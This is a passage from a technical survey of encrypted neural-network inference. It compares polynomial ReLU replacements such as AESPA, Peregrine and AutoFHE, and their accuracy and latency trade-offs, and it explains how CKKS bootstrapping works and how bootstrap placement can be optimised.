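f(x) = γ · [0.5 · (h₁(x) − μ₁)/σ₁ + 0.282 · (h₂(x) − μ₂)/σ₂] + β,

where the network learns γ and β. The constant h₀ drops out when its mean is subtracted. This block replaces both ReLU and the batch normalization before it.

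AESPA divides each term of its polynomial by that term's own standard deviation, which keeps the terms in proportion. In an ordinary quadratic, if the inputs to a channel become ten times larger, the x² term becomes a hundred times larger and would dominate the linear term. Park and colleagues tested two simpler arrangements with ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. When they normalized only before the polynomial, the training loss fluctuated and never approached zero. When they normalized only after it, the network did well on the training images but much worse than AESPA on the test images.

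None of this slows down encrypted inference. As with batch normalization, the means and standard deviations are constants after training, so f becomes an ordinary quadratic ax² + bx + c with

a = γ/(√(8π) · σ₂) and b = γ/(2σ₁),

and c collects the remaining constants. *HyPHEN* saves another level by moving the coefficients into the neighbouring layers. Completing the square shows how this can work:

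0.2x² + 0.5x + 0.2 = 0.2 · (x + 1.25)² − 0.1125.

The owner can add the 1.25 to the offset of the convolution before the activation, and put the 0.2 and the −0.1125 into the weights and offset of the next convolution. The server then only has to square the activation's input, which takes one level.

### Park's own results

AESPA was far more accurate than earlier quadratic replacements for ReLU. Park and colleagues reported 93.83% accuracy for AESPA with ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, against 71.81% for QuaIL, an earlier method that trained each layer to imitate the intermediate results of a ReLU network. Their tests on unencrypted images gave the following accuracies.

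| Network | CIFAR-10, ReLU | CIFAR-10, AESPA | CIFAR-100, ReLU | CIFAR-100, AESPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 93.95% | 92.38% | 73.45% | 71.99% |
| ResNet-18 | 95.57% | 94.96% | 77.93% | 77.40% |
| ResNet-32 | 93.85% | 93.83% | 71.66% | 63.98% |
| Pre-activation ResNet-32 | 93.21% | 91.79% | 70.21% | 67.85% |

Park and colleagues describe these accuracies as comparable to ReLU's. That is fair for most of the table, but ResNet-32 loses 7.7 points on CIFAR-100. It loses 12 points on TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes.

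The AESPA paper attributes the drop to the residual connection. A standard ResNet applies one of its ReLUs after adding the two branches, where there is no batch normalization for AESPA's block to replace, so using the block requires rearranging the network. A *pre-activation* ResNet normalizes and activates before each convolution and needs no rearranging. That version loses 2.4 points on CIFAR-100, which supports the paper's explanation. But ResNet-18 has the same kind of residual connection as ResNet-32 and loses only half a point. It has fewer layers and many more channels, so depth or width probably matters as well.

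### Do deeper networks lose more?

Ao and Boddeti trained their own networks with AESPA's activation, ran them under CKKS, and found that deeper networks lost more accuracy. *HyPHEN*, however, reports almost no accuracy loss with the same activation on the same ResNets.

The two results measure slightly different things. *HyPHEN* compares its encrypted networks with the same polynomial networks running unencrypted. Their accuracies differ by at most 0.04 points, so encryption does little harm, but this comparison doesn't show how the polynomial performs against ReLU. The two deeper networks can be compared with ReLU indirectly because the team trained them by *distillation*, in which the polynomial network learns to reproduce a pre-trained teacher's output as well as the correct labels. The teachers, presumably ordinary ReLU networks, had accuracies of 93.4% and 94.1%, and the polynomial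 networks came within 0.1 points of them.

| | Park and colleagues | *HyPHEN* | Ao and Boddeti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training length | 200 epochs | 200 epochs (ResNet-20), 240 (ResNet-32 and ResNet-44) | 200 epochs |
| Additional guidance | Soft labels | Soft labels (ResNet-20), teacher (ResNet-32 and ResNet-44) | None reported |
| Test images | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Loss on CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | Not tested | No ReLU baseline | 0.7 points |
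| Loss, ResNet-32 | 0.02 points | Under 0.1 points | 2.9 points |
| Loss, ResNet-44 | Not tested | Under 0.1 points | 3.6 points |

An epoch is one pass through the training images. *Soft labels* give the wrong classes a small share of the probability instead of none.

The basic training recipe of Park and colleagues is nearly identical to Ao and Boddeti's, down to the learning rate, momentum and weight decay. The clearest difference is the additional guidance. *HyPHEN*'s ResNet-20, trained without a teacher, is about 0.3 points more accurate than Ao and Boddeti's. For ResNet-32 and ResNet-44, which *HyPHEN* trained with a teacher, the gaps are 2.8 and 4 points. This suggests that the teacher caused the larger gaps, but Park and colleagues matched ReLU on ResNet-32 with soft labels alone. None of the three teams trained the same network with and without the guidance, so its effect remains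 uncertain.

Encryption may also have contributed, because a value too large for a bootstrap could make the encrypted network misclassify an image that the unencrypted network would have classified correctly. Ao and Boddeti give only encrypted accuracies for these networks, so the two effects can't be separated.

A careless re-implementation is a less likely explanation, because Ao and Boddeti's ResNet-32 lost 2.4 points on CIFAR-100, much less than the 7.7 that AESPA's designers lost. A quadratic can match ReLU on CIFAR-10 in networks of up to 44 layers if training goes well, but both teams that tried AESPA's activation in a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 lost accuracy. The evidence therefore doesn't support the broader claim that it is "as accurate as ReLU".

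### Starting from a trained ReLU network

AESPA normally requires training from scratch. Ling, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PEREGRINE*, argue that its separate normalization can distort the values inside a network so much that weights learned with ReLU are a poor starting point. Their own method, Peregrine, keeps those weights and adapts them in one stage:

1. Replace every activation in the trained network with a normalized polynomial.
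2. Replace max pooling with average pooling.
3. Resize the input images if necessary.
4. Fine-tune the network for a small number of epochs.

Like the precise ReLU chain, the normalized polynomial uses the identity ReLU(x) = q · ReLU(x/q), but with a separate q for each channel instead of one bound for the whole network. Peregrine scales a channel's inputs to lie between −3 and 3, applies a quartic, and scales the result back. The quartic is the one from the escape example, and comes from the Hermite polynomials up to degree 4:

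r(x) = 0.150 + 0.5x + 0.299x² − 0.0166x⁴.

If the inputs to a channel lie between −12 and 12, q is 4, and an input of 6 becomes 1.5. The quartic gives r(1.5) ≈ 1.49, and multiplying by 4 gives 5.95, close to the correct 6. Without the scaling, the same quartic would return −7.6. For inference, the scaling becomes part of the coefficients, so the server evaluates a fixed quartic for each channel, which uses three levels.

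When all channels share a single bound, those with small values get an approximation designed for the channel with the largest values. Ling and colleagues note that an earlier method using a single bound needed a composite polynomial of degree 637 (the chain of degrees 7, 7 and 13, which takes 11 levels) to avoid a large loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with fine-tuning. Scaling each channel separately makes low-degree approximations more accurate, although the error still grows with q. In the example, the largest error is 4 × 0.15 = 0.6, for inputs near zero.

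| Network on CIFAR-10 | ReLU | Peregrine |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 91.9% | 92.0% |
| ResNet-32 | 92.9% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-44 | 93.5% | 93.6% |

These accuracies appear to be for unencrypted images, since Ling and colleagues report encrypted runs only for two other networks, the object detector YOLOv5n and the image classifier MobileNetV2. The small gains over ReLU probably mean little. When Chielle and colleagues trained ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 ten times each, the accuracies had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 points. Peregrine's networks also had extra epochs of training on top of the original ones. More notably, the loss does not grow between 20 and 44 layers, whereas it did for Ao and Boddeti. On ImageNet, Peregrine loses about two points.

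### Penalties compared

Ling and colleagues object to range penalties because the designer has to choose how heavily to weigh the penalty against classification errors. Too much weight can stop the network from learning its task, and too little lets values leave the intended range. Choosing the weight may be easier than this suggests, since Chielle and colleagues used the same one for all their networks and datasets.

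*Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) still uses PILLAR's penalty and combines it with a teacher network, much as *HyPHEN* does with AESPA. It also tests three other forms of the penalty, none of which did better than PILLAR's.

Chielle and colleagues compared their own quadratic activation with PILLAR's quartic on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Relative to ReLU, PILLAR lost 6.5 points of accuracy on average and the quadratic lost 1.8. On CIFAR-10, the quadratic lost 0.8 points with ResNet-20 and 1.4 with ResNet-32. Although Chielle and colleagues were testing their own method, their results show that a lower-degree polynomial isn't necessarily less accurate. How a network is trained can matter more than whether its activation has degree 2 or 4.

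### When convolutions become the bottleneck

With a quadratic, activations take almost no time and there are fewer bootstraps, so convolutions account for more of the latency. The convolutions also become slower because they run at higher ciphertext levels. In Ao and Boddeti's test of ResNet-20, the linear layers took twice as long with AESPA's quadratic as with the precise chain of polynomials. With AESPA, they also took slightly longer than all the bootstraps combined.

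*HyPHEN* found a larger shift in runtime from bootstrapping to convolutions. It ran a ResNet-20 with AESPA's activation and MPCNN's packing on 64 processor threads. One image took 68.6 seconds and required ten bootstraps, plus 1,876 rotations in the convolutions. A bootstrap takes about 2.2 seconds on that machine, so the ten account for less than a third of the total. Most of the remaining time goes to convolutions, mainly to their rotations.

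*HyPHEN* uses ten bootstraps, twice as many as Ao and Boddeti needed, because each one restores only six levels. A residual block uses all six, two for each of its two convolutions and one for each of its two squarings. Having fewer levels shrinks an evaluation key from 1,056 megabytes to about 170, and a freshly bootstrapped ciphertext from 17 megabytes to 10.

*HyPHEN*'s own packing reduces the number of rotations to 919 and the total time to 37.6 seconds. This makes bootstrapping the largest item again in the time breakdown for one CIFAR-10 image.

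| | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutions | 14.5 s | 22.4 s | 28.4 s |
| Bootstrapping | 21.4 s | 34.2 s | 45.9 s |
| Activations | 1.4 s | 2.4 s | 3.3 s |
| Other | 0.2 s | 0.3 s | 0.4 s |
| Total | 37.6 s | 59.4 s | 78.0 s |

Reducing rotations further can make inference slower. Another arrangement of the data cut ResNet-20 to 789 rotations, but it spread the values over more ciphertexts and needed 15 bootstraps instead of 10. The run took 44.5 seconds, about seven seconds longer than the version with more rotations.

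## How much accuracy does each saved bootstrap cost?

A network can use a precise approximation of ReLU in some layers and a quadratic or no activation in others. Ao and Boddeti's program AutoFHE, presented at USENIX Security in 2024, searches for such mixtures. They compared its designs with MPCNN's precise chain and AESPA's quadratic on the same networks, encryption settings and machine, so their measurements show fairly directly how much accuracy a network loses for each bootstrap saved.

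Two layers can share a bootstrap if their activations use at most 12 levels together. Two six-level activations would fit, and so would a precise ten-level activation with a two-level quadratic. If one layer is more sensitive to approximation errors than its neighbour, the mixed pair should give higher accuracy than the even pair for the same number of bootstraps.

### What a layer can contain

AutoFHE gives each layer one of three activations.

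| Activation | Formula | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (no activation) | x | 0 |
| Quadratic | α₂x² + α₁x + α₀ | 2 |
| Composite | x · (F(x/B) + 0.5) | 3 or more |

In the composite form, F is a chain of up to six polynomials, each of degree 1, 3, 5 or 7, that approximates 0.5 · sgn(x), much like the precise ReLU chain. AutoFHE merges neighbouring polynomials if the result has a degree of at most 31, which can save a level. For example, two polynomials of degree 5 take six levels in total, while the merged polynomial of degree 25 takes five. Each layer has its own bound B, whereas MPCNN uses one bound for the whole network.

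Each layer has six possible links with five options each (four degrees, or no link), which makes 15,625 combinations per layer. ResNet-20 has 19 such layers and therefore about 10^80 possible designs. ResNet-44 has about 10^180.

### Searching with two objectives

Ao and Boddeti judge a design by the share of validation images it misclassifies and its number of bootstraps. They keep the two measures separate, so their search returns a whole trade-off front. To combine them into one score, they would have to decide in advance how many errors a bootstrap is worth, and each search would return only one design.

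The program can count bootstraps without encrypting anything. It goes through the network layer by layer, subtracting the levels each operation uses, and inserts a bootstrap whenever too few remain for the next operation. Any levels left over at that point are wasted. In their conference talk, Ao and Boddeti use this waste to explain why they minimize the number of bootstraps rather than the total depth of the polynomials. If a ciphertext has four levels left and the next polynomial needs nine, the server has to bootstrap and loses those four levels. A seven-level polynomial would lower the total depth, but the server would still have to bootstrap at the same place.

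The search itself is an *evolutionary algorithm*, which repeatedly varies a set of designs and keeps the best. For ResNet-20 it maintains 20 designs over ten generations. Each generation has these steps:

1. Select 120 parents. For each one, draw three designs at random and take the best of them.
2. Swap the activations of randomly chosen layers between pairs of parents.
3. Fine-tune each new network for five epochs, starting from the weights of the original ReLU network, and measure its accuracy on 10,000 images drawn from the training set.
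4. Keep the best 20 of the old and new designs.
5. Select 120 parents again and change the degrees of their polynomials. The program lowers a degree by two with a probability of 50% and raises it by two with a probability of 30%.
6. Find coefficients for the changed polynomials, fine-tune and test the networks, and again keep the best 20.

A design is "best" if no other design has both fewer errors and fewer bootstraps. When too many designs qualify, the program keeps those that differ most from the rest, so that the set covers the full range of trade-offs between accuracy and bootstraps. One ResNet-20 search fine-tunes 2,400 networks. Ao and Boddeti then fine-tune the resulting designs for 90 epochs and test them on encrypted images.

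### Finding coefficients

A composite activation may have dozens of coefficients. AutoFHE finds them by *differential evolution*, which needs no gradients and so avoids the problem of exploding gradients. It keeps a set of candidate coefficient vectors. To improve a candidate, it adds half the difference between two others, then randomly mixes the entries of the old and new vectors. The result replaces the old candidate if it fits at least as well.

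The program adjusts one link at a time while holding the others fixed. For each link it first searches for the coefficients that determine the polynomial's shape, then for a divisor β that determines its height. Without a small penalty on β², the search tends to result in large divisors, which shrink the output until different shapes are hard to tell apart. The program goes through the chain 100 times from each of ten random starting points and keeps the best result.

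Ao and Boddeti describe AutoFHE as approximating the whole network's function instead of individual ReLUs. That applies to the choice of degrees and the fine-tuning, which both depend on the network's final output, but the coefficient search fits each chain separately to 0.5 · sgn(x). The search minimizes the average error, whereas the precise ReLU chain minimizes the largest error.

### ReLU's gradient in the backward pass

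During fine-tuning, AutoFHE computes the composite polynomial activations in the forward pass, so their errors affect the training loss. In the backward pass, it replaces the composite's slope with ReLU's, which is 0 or 1, to prevent exploding gradients.

This works because the composite activation stays close to ReLU. A quadratic differs too much from ReLU, so the software uses the quadratic's true slope, 2α₂x + α₁. The slope of the identity is 1.

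AutoFHE's training loss gives a weight of 0.1 to the correct labels and 0.9 to matching the output of the original ReLU network, which serves as a teacher. *HyPHEN* also used a teacher for its deeper networks.

### The three methods side by side

The latencies below are for Ao and Boddeti's batches of 96 images on 96 threads. For CIFAR-10 they report two AutoFHE designs per network.

| CIFAR-10 | Method | Bootstraps | Ciphertext accuracy | Latency, 96 images | Amortized latency |
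|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | MPCNN | 18 | 92.59% | 9,481 s | 99 s |
| | AutoFHE | 11 | 92.89% | 7,191 s | 75 s |
| | AutoFHE | 5 | 91.96% | 4,295 s | 45 s |
| | AESPA | 5 | 91.92% | 4,554 s | 47 s |
| ResNet-32 | MPCNN | 30 | 93.39% | 16,910 s | 176 s |
| | AutoFHE | 19 | 93.56% | 12,111 s | 126 s |
| | AutoFHE | 8 | 93.16% | 6,860 s | 71 s |
| | AESPA | 8 | 90.60% | 6,841 s | 71 s |
| ResNet-44 | MPCNN | 42 | 93.57% | 24,082 s | 251 s |
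| | AutoFHE | 22 | 93.65% | 15,769 s | 164 s |
| | AutoFHE | 8 | 92.55% | 8,078 s | 84 s |
| | AESPA | 11 | 90.11% | 9,345 s | 97 s |
| VGG-11 | MPCNN | 9 | 90.41% | 5,221 s | 54 s |
| | AutoFHE | 4 | 90.69% | 2,879 s | 30 s |
| | AutoFHE | 1 | 86.78% | 1,515 s | 16 s |
| | AESPA | 2 | 88.97% | 2,112 s | 22 s |

On CIFAR-100 they tested two networks and report one AutoFHE design for each.

| CIFAR-100 | Method | Bootstraps | Ciphertext accuracy | Latency, 96 images | Amortized latency |
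|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | MPCNN | 30 | 70.59% | 15,693 s | 163 s |
| | AutoFHE | 16 | 71.34% | 10,969 s | 114 s |
| | AESPA | 8 | 68.43% | 7,171 s | 75 s |
| VGG-11 | MPCNN | 9 | 63.95% | 5,148 s | 54 s |
| | AutoFHE | 7 | 64.31% | 4,562 s | 48 s |
| | AESPA | 2 | 62.90% | 2,225 s | 23 s |

(The comparison also includes REDsec, a network for another encryption scheme, TFHE. It was less accurate than AutoFHE's fastest ResNet-20 and took 24 to 103 times as long per image.)

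In all six cases, an AutoFHE design is both faster and more accurate than MPCNN. The speedup ranges from 1.13 times for VGG-11 on CIFAR-100 to 1.81 times for the same network on CIFAR-10. AutoFHE's advantage over AESPA is less consistent. No AutoFHE design beats AESPA's VGG-11 on both speed and accuracy for CIFAR-10, and the same is true of both AESPA networks for CIFAR-100.

### Exchange rates

The first bootstraps that AutoFHE removes don't seem to reduce accuracy. ResNet-44 goes from 42 bootstraps to 22 and becomes 0.08 points more accurate. Removing more does reduce accuracy, and comparing the two AutoFHE designs for each CIFAR-10 network gives the loss per bootstrap removed.

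| Network | Bootstraps | Accuracy lost | Amortized time saved | Points lost per bootstrap | Points lost per 10 s saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 11 → 5 | 0.93 points | 30 s | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-32 | 19 → 8 | 0.40 points | 55 s | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-44 | 22 → 8 | 1.10 points | 80 s | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| VGG-11 | 4 → 1 | 3.91 points | 14 s | 1.30 | 2.8 |

VGG-11 loses nearly 40 times as much accuracy per second saved as ResNet-32 does. VGG-11 starts with only ten activations and four bootstraps, so removing three bootstraps changes most of the network. Even going from AESPA's two bootstraps to AutoFHE's one lowers accuracy by 2.19 points and saves only six seconds per image.

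The accuracy lost per saved bootstrap on ResNet-32 is uncertain, because 0.40 points is only 40 test images. Judging by the variation Chielle and colleagues measured, two training runs of the same network will often differ by that much. The true loss could be close to zero or twice the measured figure. The loss on VGG-11 is far too large to be due to chance.

Amortized figures also understate how much time a customer saves. Cutting the number of bootstraps in ResNet-32 from 19 to eight shortens the wait for the full batch from 202 minutes to 114.

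A service can also save time by switching to a smaller network. Across all the CIFAR-10 measurements, these designs make up the trade-off front.

| Design | Bootstraps | Accuracy | Amortized latency | Extra seconds per point gained over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, AutoFHE | 1 | 86.78% | 16 s | |
| VGG-11, AESPA | 2 | 88.97% | 22 s | 3 |
| VGG-11, AutoFHE | 4 | 90.69% | 30 s | 5 |
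| ResNet-20, AutoFHE | 5 | 91.96% | 45 s | 12 |
| ResNet-32, AutoFHE | 8 | 93.16% | 71 s | 22 |
| ResNet-32, AutoFHE | 19 | 93.56% | 126 s | 137 |
| ResNet-44, AutoFHE | 22 | 93.65% | 164 s | 423 |

Above 93% accuracy, each additional point adds much more latency. The last step classifies nine more images correctly out of 10,000, which may be due to chance. ResNet-20 with 11 bootstraps isn't on the Pareto front, because ResNet-32 with eight is slightly faster and 0.27 points more accurate. On these figures, a deeper network with crude activations is at least as good a choice as a shallower one with precise activations.

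### Why time falls more slowly than the count

AutoFHE cuts the number of bootstraps in ResNet-20 from MPCNN's 18 to five, a 72% reduction, but latency falls by only 55%. Ao and Boddeti timed the parts of each run separately.

| Bootstraps | Bootstrapping | Activations | Convolutions and other linear layers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (MPCNN) | 7,138 s | 1,067 s | 1,180 s | 9,385 s |
| 11 (AutoFHE) | 4,473 s | 388 s | 2,142 s | 7,003 s |
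| 5 (AutoFHE) | 2,092 s | 115 s | 2,014 s | 4,221 s |

Bootstrapping time falls by 71%, almost exactly in proportion to the number of bootstraps. But the linear layers take 71% longer, because AutoFHE's shallower activations often leave the ciphertext at a higher level than MPCNN's do.

If the linear layers had still taken 1,180 seconds, the total time would have fallen by 64%. Even then, it could not have fallen by 72%, because the server has to compute the convolutions regardless of the number of bootstraps.

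In ResNet-20, this slowdown occurs when the number of bootstraps drops from 18 to 11. Removing those first seven bootstraps therefore saves only 327 seconds of the batch's run time per bootstrap, while removing the next six saves 483 seconds per bootstrap. In ResNet-32, the linear layers slow down at both steps, and their run time rises from 2,104 seconds to 2,962 and then to 3,540.

Chielle and colleagues ran the published code for MPCNN and AutoFHE on a different server. Their absolute times are much shorter, apparently because they ran one image at a time, but the relative savings are similar.

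| Network | Bootstraps | Time in the re-run | Reduction in the re-run | Reduction in the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 18 → 11 | 2,748 → 2,147 s | 22% | 24% |
| | 18 → 5 | 2,748 → 1,173 s | 57% | 55% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 30 → 19 | 4,392 → 3,114 s | 29% | 28% |
| | 30 → 8 | 4,392 → 1,939 s | 56% | 59% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 30 → 16 | 4,316 → 3,100 s | 28% | 30% |

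The re-run lists the same accuracies as the original paper, to two decimal places, so it supports the timings but adds little evidence about accuracy.

The number of bootstraps predicts run time reasonably well in designs that use many, but poorly as the number falls. In the designs with the fewest bootstraps, linear layers take 53% of the time for ResNet-32, 58% for ResNet-44 and 72% for VGG-11. AutoFHE treats two designs with the same number of bootstraps as equally fast, even if one runs its convolutions at much higher levels. A search that minimized predicted run time might find faster designs.

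### Which layers keep precise polynomials

Ao and Boddeti chart how many levels each activation uses in the eight CIFAR-10 designs. The numbers of activations of each kind are as follows.

| Design | No activation | Quadratic | Composite | Most levels in one activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 4 bootstraps | 0 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| VGG-11, 1 bootstrap | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| ResNet-20, 11 bootstraps | 2 | 2 | 15 | 9 |
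| ResNet-20, 5 bootstraps | 5 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| ResNet-32, 19 bootstraps | 9 | 2 | 20 | 12 |
| ResNet-32, 8 bootstraps | 15 | 16 | 0 | 2 |
| ResNet-44, 22 bootstraps | 21 | 1 | 21 | 14 |
| ResNet-44, 8 bootstraps | 27 | 16 | 0 | 2 |

In VGG-11 with four bootstraps, the first three activations are the most precise and use 9 to 11 levels. The fourth, sixth and ninth are composites of three to six levels, and the rest are quadratic. ResNet-20 with five bootstraps also has its deepest polynomials at the start, and it has composites in layers 1, 2, 4, 10 and 13.

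ResNet-44 with 22 bootstraps has the opposite pattern. The search removed the first 11 activations and put the deepest polynomial, at 14 levels, in the last layer. Ao and Boddeti conclude that the pattern of depths stretches with the length of the network, and that a designer could therefore reuse a short network's pattern in a longer one. They base this on two pairs of designs that look alike in the chart, VGG-11 with ResNet-20 and ResNet-20 with ResNet-32, but ResNet-44 does not fit their conclusion.

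They also conclude that each network's low-bootstrap and high-bootstrap designs have precise polynomials in the same places. Only ResNet-20 can support this, since the other networks' low-bootstrap designs have no composites. There is better evidence that some activations are dispensable. The search removed nine activations from the 19-bootstrap ResNet-32 design, and seven of them are also missing from the eight-bootstrap design. Both designs come from the same search, though, so a shared ancestor could explain part of the overlap.

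As a further improvement, Ao and Boddeti suggest merging consecutive layers that have no activations between them. These layers are all linear, so the owner could combine them into one to save levels. In ResNet-44, the 12 convolutions before the first remaining activation could become one. But its filter would cover 25 by 25 pixels instead of 3 by 3, so the merged layer could need many more rotations than one ordinary convolution.

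### Does mixing explain the accuracy?

Ao and Boddeti report in their abstract that AutoFHE is up to 2.56 points more accurate than low-degree methods. That figure comes from ResNet-32 with eight bootstraps, which has no high-degree polynomials. Its only activations are 16 quadratics, compared with 31 in AESPA's version. ResNet-44 with eight bootstraps, which beats AESPA by 2.44 points, also has no high-degree polynomials. The only low-bootstrap design with high-degree composite polynomials is ResNet-20's, which beats AESPA by 0.04 points, or four images.

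Differences in training are a more likely explanation. AutoFHE's networks had pretrained weights and a teacher, while Ao and Boddeti trained their AESPA networks from scratch and reported no teacher. They also had to adapt Park and colleagues' method to CKKS. AESPA's quadratic did much better on the same two networks when *HyPHEN* trained them with a teacher. Removing activations may also have made the networks easier to train, but Ao and Boddeti did not test this separately.

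Researchers disagree about why networks with simple polynomials lose accuracy. Ao and Boddeti attribute the loss to a weaker ability to learn useful features. *Activate Me!* (2025) similarly concludes that low-degree activations lose expressive power as networks get deeper. Chielle and colleagues instead attribute most of the loss to training methods.

AutoFHE's ResNet-32 result supports Chielle and colleagues' argument, since the network has only 16 quadratics and its accuracy is 0.30 points below that of the unencrypted ReLU network. Composing 16 quadratics can produce polynomials of degree 2^16, or 65,536, in the pixel values, so depth alone does not make such a network less expressive. But AutoFHE's training does not always close the gap, as ResNet-44 with 16 quadratics is 1.17 points less accurate than its ReLU original.

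Fine-tuning also complicates the comparison with MPCNN, which uses the original weights unchanged. AutoFHE trains its networks for 90 more epochs with a teacher network. In four of the six cases, they end up 0.10 to 0.53 points more accurate than the unencrypted ReLU network they started from. A rougher imitation of ReLU is unlikely to have caused this improvement. A fairer test would give the ReLU network the same additional training before replacing its activations with the precise chain, but Ao and Boddeti do not report one. Removing the first bootstraps may therefore reduce accuracy slightly, with the extra training hiding the loss. Fine-tuning does not affect the time savings, because it changes the values of the weights but not the number of operations.

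### The cost of searching

Searches took from 12 hours for VGG-11 on CIFAR-100 to 88 hours for ResNet-44. Each ran on one GPU, with 100 CPU threads to help find coefficients. The owner needs the training images and has to repeat the search for each new network or dataset, whereas MPCNN requires no search.

The search is a small expense for a busy service. It took 64 hours for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, and the resulting design, with 19 bootstraps, saves 80 minutes of server time per 96 images compared with MPCNN. If a GPU hour costs as much as a server hour, the savings cover the cost of the search after 48 batches, or about 4,600 images.

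## Where should bootstraps go, and can a network do without them?

AutoFHE reduces the number of bootstraps by changing a network's activations. A designer can also keep the activations and look for better places to bootstrap, or make the network shallow enough to run on its initial levels alone. The choice depends on how many levels a bootstrap uses and how many it leaves for the network.

### The four steps of a bootstrap

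A ciphertext at level zero has one prime left, q₀, as its modulus. Decryption computes b + a·s and keeps the remainder modulo q₀, which is the message polynomial m with its small error. Before this reduction, the sum is m + q₀·I, where I is a polynomial with small integer coefficients that only the key's owner can work out.

Yang and colleagues divide a bootstrap into four steps:

1. **Raising the modulus.** The server keeps the pair (b, a) but treats it as a ciphertext with a much larger modulus Q. The ciphertext now has many levels, but decryption no longer removes q₀·I.
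2. **Coefficients to slots.** The unwanted multiples of q₀ sit in the coefficients of a polynomial, and the server can only compute on slots. It multiplies the ciphertext by the matrix of a Fourier transform, which moves the coefficients into slots.
3. **Approximate modular reduction.** In every slot, the server evaluates a polynomial that approximates the remainder modulo q₀.
4. **Slots to coefficients.** The reverse transform turns the cleaned values back into coefficients, and the slots again hold the numbers they held before the bootstrap.

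Suppose q₀ is 100, a coefficient of m is 7 and the unknown multiple is 3. After the modulus is larger, the coefficient is 307. A sine with period 100 gives the same value for 7, 107 and 307:

(100/2π) · sin(2π · 307/100) ≈ 6.78.

An arcsine then corrects 6.78 to 7. The server approximates both functions with polynomials, which must cover every multiple of q₀ likely to occur.

Every step except the first involves multiplication and so uses levels. Software usually splits each transform matrix into a few sparser factors to save rotations, and each factor takes one level. The sine and arcsine take most of the remaining levels. A ciphertext may therefore have to be raised to level 30 to leave the network 16 levels.

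A newer family of bootstrapping methods, based on complex roots of unity, uses fewer levels. However, *Low-Latency Bootstrapping for CKKS using Roots of Unity* (2026) states that the number of operations in its method grows linearly with the number of values, while in the original method it grows logarithmically. The original is therefore more efficient for large vectors, such as the thousands of values in a ResNet layer.

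### Computing the activation during the bootstrap

Many recent implementations do the fourth step first. They move the slots into the coefficients while the ciphertext is still small, then raise the modulus, move the coefficients back into the slots and finish with the modular reduction. During the reduction, the slots therefore hold the network's own values plus the multiples of q₀, so the server can replace the reduction with another function of period q₀ that also computes the activation. Researchers call this *functional bootstrapping*.

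RBOOT, the method that computes ReLU inside the bootstrap, works in this way. Let t be the content of a slot divided by q₀, including the unknown multiple. For messages between −q₀/4 and q₀/4, Yang and colleagues use the identity

ReLU(t mod 1) = arcsin(sin 2πt)/4π − arcsin(cos 4πt)/8π + 1/16.

If the message is 0.1 and the multiple is 3, t is 3.1, and the three terms are 0.05, −0.0125 and 0.0625, which add up to 0.1. If the message is −0.1, t is 2.9. The first term becomes −0.05, the others stay the same, and the sum is zero.

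Another form of functional bootstrapping evaluates a lookup table, which can describe any function on a limited set of whole numbers. In *From LUT to Layer*, Saldanha, Horn and colleagues tested it in 2026 on MNIST handwritten digits, using networks with one hidden layer of 30 or 100 neurons. They compared it with an ordinary bootstrap followed by a polynomial activation.

| ReLU network | Lookup table: time | Accuracy | Polynomial: time | Accuracy | Accuracy, unencrypted |
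|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 neurons | 67 s | 78% | 150 s | 96% | 96% |
| 100 neurons | 99 s | 84% | 351 s | 86% | 94% |

The test used only 50 images, so each image counts for two percentage points of accuracy. The lookup table did better than the polynomial with activations that jump between two values. With 100 neurons and a step function, the lookup table classified all 50 images correctly, while the polynomial classified 24 correctly.

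The combined bootstrap and activation took longer with the lookup table, 48 seconds against 25 in the larger ReLU network. The time saved came from the first linear layer, which took 48 seconds instead of 301. Saldanha and colleagues attribute this to the layer's lower level, 28 instead of 32, but that difference seems too small to explain a sixfold gap. The result is weak evidence about ResNets because the test did not include their convolutions or depth.

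In *BootNet*, Yang, Niu and colleagues (2026) extend RBOOT so that one bootstrap per layer also performs the convolution. The convolution can be combined with the bootstrap's two transforms because all three are linear maps. They tested the method on ResNets for ImageNet.

### Placement as a shortest path

With ordinary bootstraps, the simplest policy is to bootstrap a ciphertext only when it has no levels left. This often uses more bootstraps than necessary in networks with residual connections. Even in a plain chain of layers it can waste time, because the position of a bootstrap determines the level at which every later layer runs.

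Orion's compiler treats bootstrap placement as a shortest-path problem. It builds a graph with one node for each level at which each layer could run. Each node is weighted by the layer's estimated running time at that level. An edge between two nodes adds the time of a bootstrap if the second layer needs a higher level than the first one leaves. The shortest path from input to output is the fastest run.

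For example, a server might run four convolutions in a row that use one level each. A convolution takes 1 second at level 1, 2 seconds at level 2 and 3 seconds at level 3. A bootstrap takes 10 seconds and restores the ciphertext to level 3. The customer may send the image at any of the three levels, and the server can discard levels in almost no time.

The compiler goes through the convolutions in order and notes the shortest total time, in seconds, for finishing each one at each level.

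| | Run at level 1 | Run at level 2 | Run at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Convolution 2 | 3 | 5 | 14 |
| Convolution 3 | 6 | 15 | 16 |
| Convolution 4 | 16 | 18 | 19 |

Convolution 2 can finish in 3 seconds at level 1 if convolution 1 ran at level 2. Running convolution 2 at level 3 requires a bootstrap, so the best total is 1 + 10 + 3 = 14 seconds.

The shortest complete run takes 16 seconds. In it, the first two convolutions run at levels 2 and 1, a bootstrap follows, and the last two convolutions run at levels 2 and 1 again. A server that bootstrapped only when the ciphertext ran out of levels would start at level 3 and bootstrap after the third convolution, and the whole run would take at least 17 seconds.

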